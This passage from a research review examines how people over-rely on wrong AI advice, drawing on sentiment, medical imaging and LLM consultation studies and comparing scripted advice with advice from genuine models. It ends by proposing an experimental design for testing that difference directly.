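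In the pooled data, genuine models were somewhat more likely to err on cases that unaided people also got wrong. Based on the published shares of agreement and disagreement, unaided people were right on roughly 73% of the cases the AI got right and 57% of those it got wrong. The correlation between human and AI errors is therefore modest, at about 0.15, and some of it may come from differences between the datasets.

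Even this modest correlation raises the over-reliance score. If people give up 20% of their right answers when wrong advice contradicts them, they will agree with about 54% of the AI's errors in data like these. If researchers placed the same number of errors at random, unaided people would be right on about 69% of those cases, and the score would be about 45%. Random placement would therefore understate over-reliance by about 10 percentage points for a typical model in this collection.

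### Explanations and wrong advice

Experiments with scripted advisors have produced mixed results on whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. Explanations of the hiring recommendations barely helped, while a highlighted route reduced over-reliance in large mazes. Results with genuine models are similarly mixed.

The best-known study with a genuine model is by Bansal and colleagues. In 2021 they had crowd workers decide whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. Participants saw the prediction and confidence score of a neural network trained on such reviews, and learned after each review whether they had been right. The researchers chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews that people in a pilot study had found unambiguous and that the network classified about as accurately as people did. The network was right on 84% of them, and unaided people were right on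 88% of the book reviews. Two of the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice* come from this study.

One group saw only the prediction and the confidence score. Others also saw an explanation in one of four forms:

- the words that most influenced the predicted label
- the words that most influenced each of the two possible labels
- the first form when the network was confident and the second when it wasn't
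- a version of the third form in which a human expert had chosen the highlighted phrases

The explanations didn't improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with the confidence score. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. The expert's highlights, which were in effect a scripted explanation attached to a genuine prediction, didn't clearly help either.

The cost-benefit account from the maze experiments would predict this. Someone who can judge a short review by reading it gains little from highlighted words, just as participants gained little from seeing the route through a small maze. The law-school questions in the same study were harder, but the later reanalysis found that the main problem there was misjudging which answers to accept rather than accepting too many.

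A skin cancer study by Chanda and colleagues, also among the ten datasets, tested specialists, who diagnosed images first alone, then with a network's diagnosis, and finally with its diagnosis and an explanation that named suspicious features and marked them on the image. The explanation did not further improve accuracy. Because the clinicians were seeing the same images for the third time, practice should, if anything, have made the explanation look helpful. Across all 16 sets of results with explanations in *Beyond AI advice*, people did not consistently get better at telling right advice from wrong, nor did they consistently accept advice more or less readily.

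Generative models may be different, because they can give reasons that a reader can follow and check. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people's gain over working alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. In the *AutoAnalysis* data, the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because it comes from comparing different experiments, and because they tested many such factors without correcting for multiple tests.

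Individual experiments with language models have had mixed results on whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, reasons from a language model helped people reject wrong answers to law-school questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while cited sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

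An explanation's effect depends more on whether it exposes the error in the advice than on whether a researcher or a real model wrote the advice. Studies with scripted advice got this broad finding right, but they are less reliable for estimating the size of the effect, because researchers can make an explanation as revealing as they like.

### Reading medical images

Some of the most alarming results with scripted advice come from medical imaging. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had radiologists assign each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The supposed AI suggested the right category for ten practice mammograms before the 40 test cases described earlier. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points among inexperienced radiologists and by 37 points among the most experienced.

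These falls compare cases with wrong suggestions to cases with right ones. The radiologists didn't rate any mammograms without the AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from right suggestions helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm. Lyell and colleagues tested medical students with scripted X-ray findings, but gave them no advice on some patients. The students were 32 points less accurate with wrong findings than with right ones, but only 11 points less accurate than with no findings.

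In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which appears to have used a working system, participants interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a heatmap. Students became 13.0 points more accurate when the AI was right and 9.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Across all participants, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 4.8. Compared with unaided performance, scripted and apparently genuine errors seem to reduce students' accuracy by about the same amount. The similarity may be partly luck, since the tasks differed and only the X-ray participants had to answer before seeing the advice.

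The effect of experience also appears with more than one kind of advisor. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries, with and without AI marks. Some marks pointed to harmless features, such as a slight widening where one artery branches from another. Detection software could plausibly make these mistakes, but about half of the 20 scans contained them, so the researchers must have chosen the cases.

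| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and wrong suggestions | Falsely marked scans called unremarkable, without and with the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% and 19.8% | 63.3% and 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% and 24.8% | 60.0% and 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% and 45.5% | 63.3% and 63.3% |

Inexperienced readers were easily misled in both experiments. The most experienced radiologists still lost a good deal of accuracy on the mammograms, but the false aneurysm marks didn't change how many scans the most experienced readers called unremarkable. Each group had only 30 such readings, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

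The BI-RADS scale may also have contributed to the difference. A radiologist can move a mammogram by one category without changing her view of it much, and a suggested category may be enough to make her do so. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, another experiment with planted errors, groups the categories into benign, intermediate and malignant, and counts an answer as wrong only if it falls in a different group from the correct one. Some of the errors that Dratsch and colleagues recorded might not count as errors under this rule.

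Other studies of working systems look more reassuring. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents changed their BI-RADS category in only 9.7% of 2,230 readings after seeing the AI's output. They also flagged more of the cases that experts considered suspicious (82.3%, up from 72.0%). But residents had a reason to change a rating only when the AI disagreed with them, which was probably uncommon, and they had already committed to a first answer. The AI could therefore still have influenced them strongly in the cases where they disagreed.

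Radiologists can also be more skeptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared screening where an AI gave the first opinion with screening where a person did. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of making the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. Those frequent false alarms may have taught the second readers to doubt the AI.

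The Swedish MASAI trial tested a genuine model in a population screening program by randomly assigning nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that with AI, doctors found cancer in 6.4 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, while the reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

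The MASAI result doesn't contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because a system can mislead people whenever it is wrong and still help them overall. Suppose inexperienced readers rate 70% of mammograms correctly without help. If they got 79.7% right with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones, they would benefit from any system that was wrong less than about 16% of the time. The scripted AI was wrong more often than that, in 30% of the test cases. MASAI measured the overall result of using a good system. A hospital needs to know that as well as how readers perform when a system fails, and the scripted experiment can only measure the latter.

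### Planted errors and open consultation

Experiments with language models range from showing participants fixed wrong answers to letting them converse freely with the model. In a review, Blanchard and colleagues list how wrong information arose in 18 studies of AI-assisted tasks. In some, the researchers inserted false statements into a model's responses or mixed invented answers with correct ones. The review describes the errors as naturalistic in only one study, though a few others may also have relied on the model's own mistakes.

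*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* is one of the closest live-model counterparts to experiments with scripted advice. In March and April 2026, 342 Chinese undergraduates each answered 24 four-option questions about logic, data or the credibility of claims. A third worked alone. The others gave a first answer, consulted GPT-5.4 with a standard opening prompt and up to two follow-up questions, then gave a final answer. Half of those who consulted it also had to write down their own reasons, identify which part of the AI's explanation rested on evidence, and say what would make them reject it.

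Two coders identified the last answer ChatGPT had recommended in each conversation. That answer was right 66.7% of the time, with almost no difference between the two groups. When it was wrong, students without the reflection questions ended up with the same answer in 62.4% of cases, compared with 39.7% for those who had to reflect. The 62.4% is close to the 64% for the scripted meal advisor, and the effect of reflection resembles that of the cognitive forcing designs in the meal study.

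However, the published figures conflict. Students without the reflection questions reportedly followed 59% of all recommendations. If they followed 62.4% of the wrong ones, they must have followed only about 57% of the right ones. Even if everyone who rejected wrong advice then chose the right answer, their final accuracy could have been at most about 51%, but the reported figure is 72.4%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or misdescribed. GPT-5.4 also missed a third of the questions, which is surprising given how short they were. The study's design is a useful model for others, but its results are weak evidence that students treat live and scripted advice alike.

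Open consultation can also fail because users must describe the problem well enough to get good advice, a step that a fixed script leaves out. Sánchez reports that in the 2024 trial in which physicians consulted GPT-4 about difficult cases, they scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Bean and colleagues, who ran the study with naturalistic errors, had members of the public consult language models about ten medical scenarios. These participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources.

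Over-reliance can't explain why the doctors scored lower than the model, because a doctor who copied every answer of a model that scores 92% would also score 92%. Either the doctors rejected good answers, or they never received them because they had left out details or asked narrower questions. If researchers had scripted an advisor with 92% accuracy and shown its answers to every doctor, they could have measured only the first problem.

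Planted errors remain useful for studying what happens when the advice is wrong. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

The evidence on warnings is similar for simulated and genuine advisors. A single instruction to be cautious had little effect on people sorting images with a scripted AI, and the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice in an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, as they helped people catch errors in three tasks in experiments by Cabrera and colleagues.

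### The missing direct comparison

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to scripted or genuine advice of equal accuracy. The closest studies vary something else. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, varied whether people thought identical advice came from an AI. A direct test would keep the label the same and vary whether the advice was scripted or came from a genuine model.

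*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) compared advice written by a language model with advice written by people, but it concerned honesty instead of accuracy. Participants read advice that encouraged either honest or dishonest behavior, then reported the result of a die roll. In the groups that weren't told who had written the advice, the average report after honest advice was 4.00 with the model's text and 3.92 with the human text. After dishonest advice, the averages were 4.59 and 4.58. Participants guessed the author correctly 401 times out of 803, no better than chance.

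This suggests that people can write text that passes for a model's and has a similar effect, at least for short advice and the model used. The comparison isn't very precise, because the type of advice changed reports by about 0.6 points, and that effect could still differ by 0.3 to 0.5 points between human-written and model-written advice. Moral encouragement also has no error trials, so the experiment doesn't test whether people catch a model's mistakes as often as invented ones.

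A direct test could start with a pool of 200 cases with known answers and a genuine model that gets 160 of them right. A separate group of people would answer the cases unaided. Each participant in the main experiment would then judge 20 cases, of which the model had got 16 right and four wrong, with one of three advisors:

1. Replayed advice, with the model's own answers, confidence scores and explanations.
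2. Advice that is right and wrong on the same cases as the model, but with answers, scores and explanations written by researchers.
3. Written advice with its four errors on randomly chosen cases.

The first two advisors differ only in content, so comparing them would show whether invented mistakes are easier or harder to catch than real ones. The second and third differ only in where the errors fall. Researchers should draw different cases for different participants, because otherwise the result might depend on four unusual errors. They should also give everyone the same description, such as "This advice comes from an AI or from researchers imitating one, and is right 80% of the time." This description would be true for all three groups and would keep their beliefs about the source from differing.

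Showing that two advisors produce the same behavior takes more participants than showing that they differ. Suppose people accept about 45% of wrong advice, each person sees four errors, and the correlation between one person's responses to them is 0.2. If there is truly no difference between the advisors, researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than 10 percentage points, and about 680 per group for more than 5 points. Even the smaller experiment would be informative, because 10 points is roughly the bias that random placement would cause for the average model in *Beyond AI advice*.

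If the first two groups behaved alike and the third accepted wrong advice less often, researchers could keep writing their own advice, as long as they placed the errors on cases that people also find hard. If the first two groups differed, placing the errors better wouldn't be enough, and researchers would need to use mistakes made by a real model.

Studies of live conversation need a different design, because each user's questions affect how accurate the model's advice is. Researchers could pair each participant who consults a model with another who reads the same conversation and completes the same task. Both would receive the same advice, errors included, so any difference in how often they followed it would come from whether they had asked the questions themselves.
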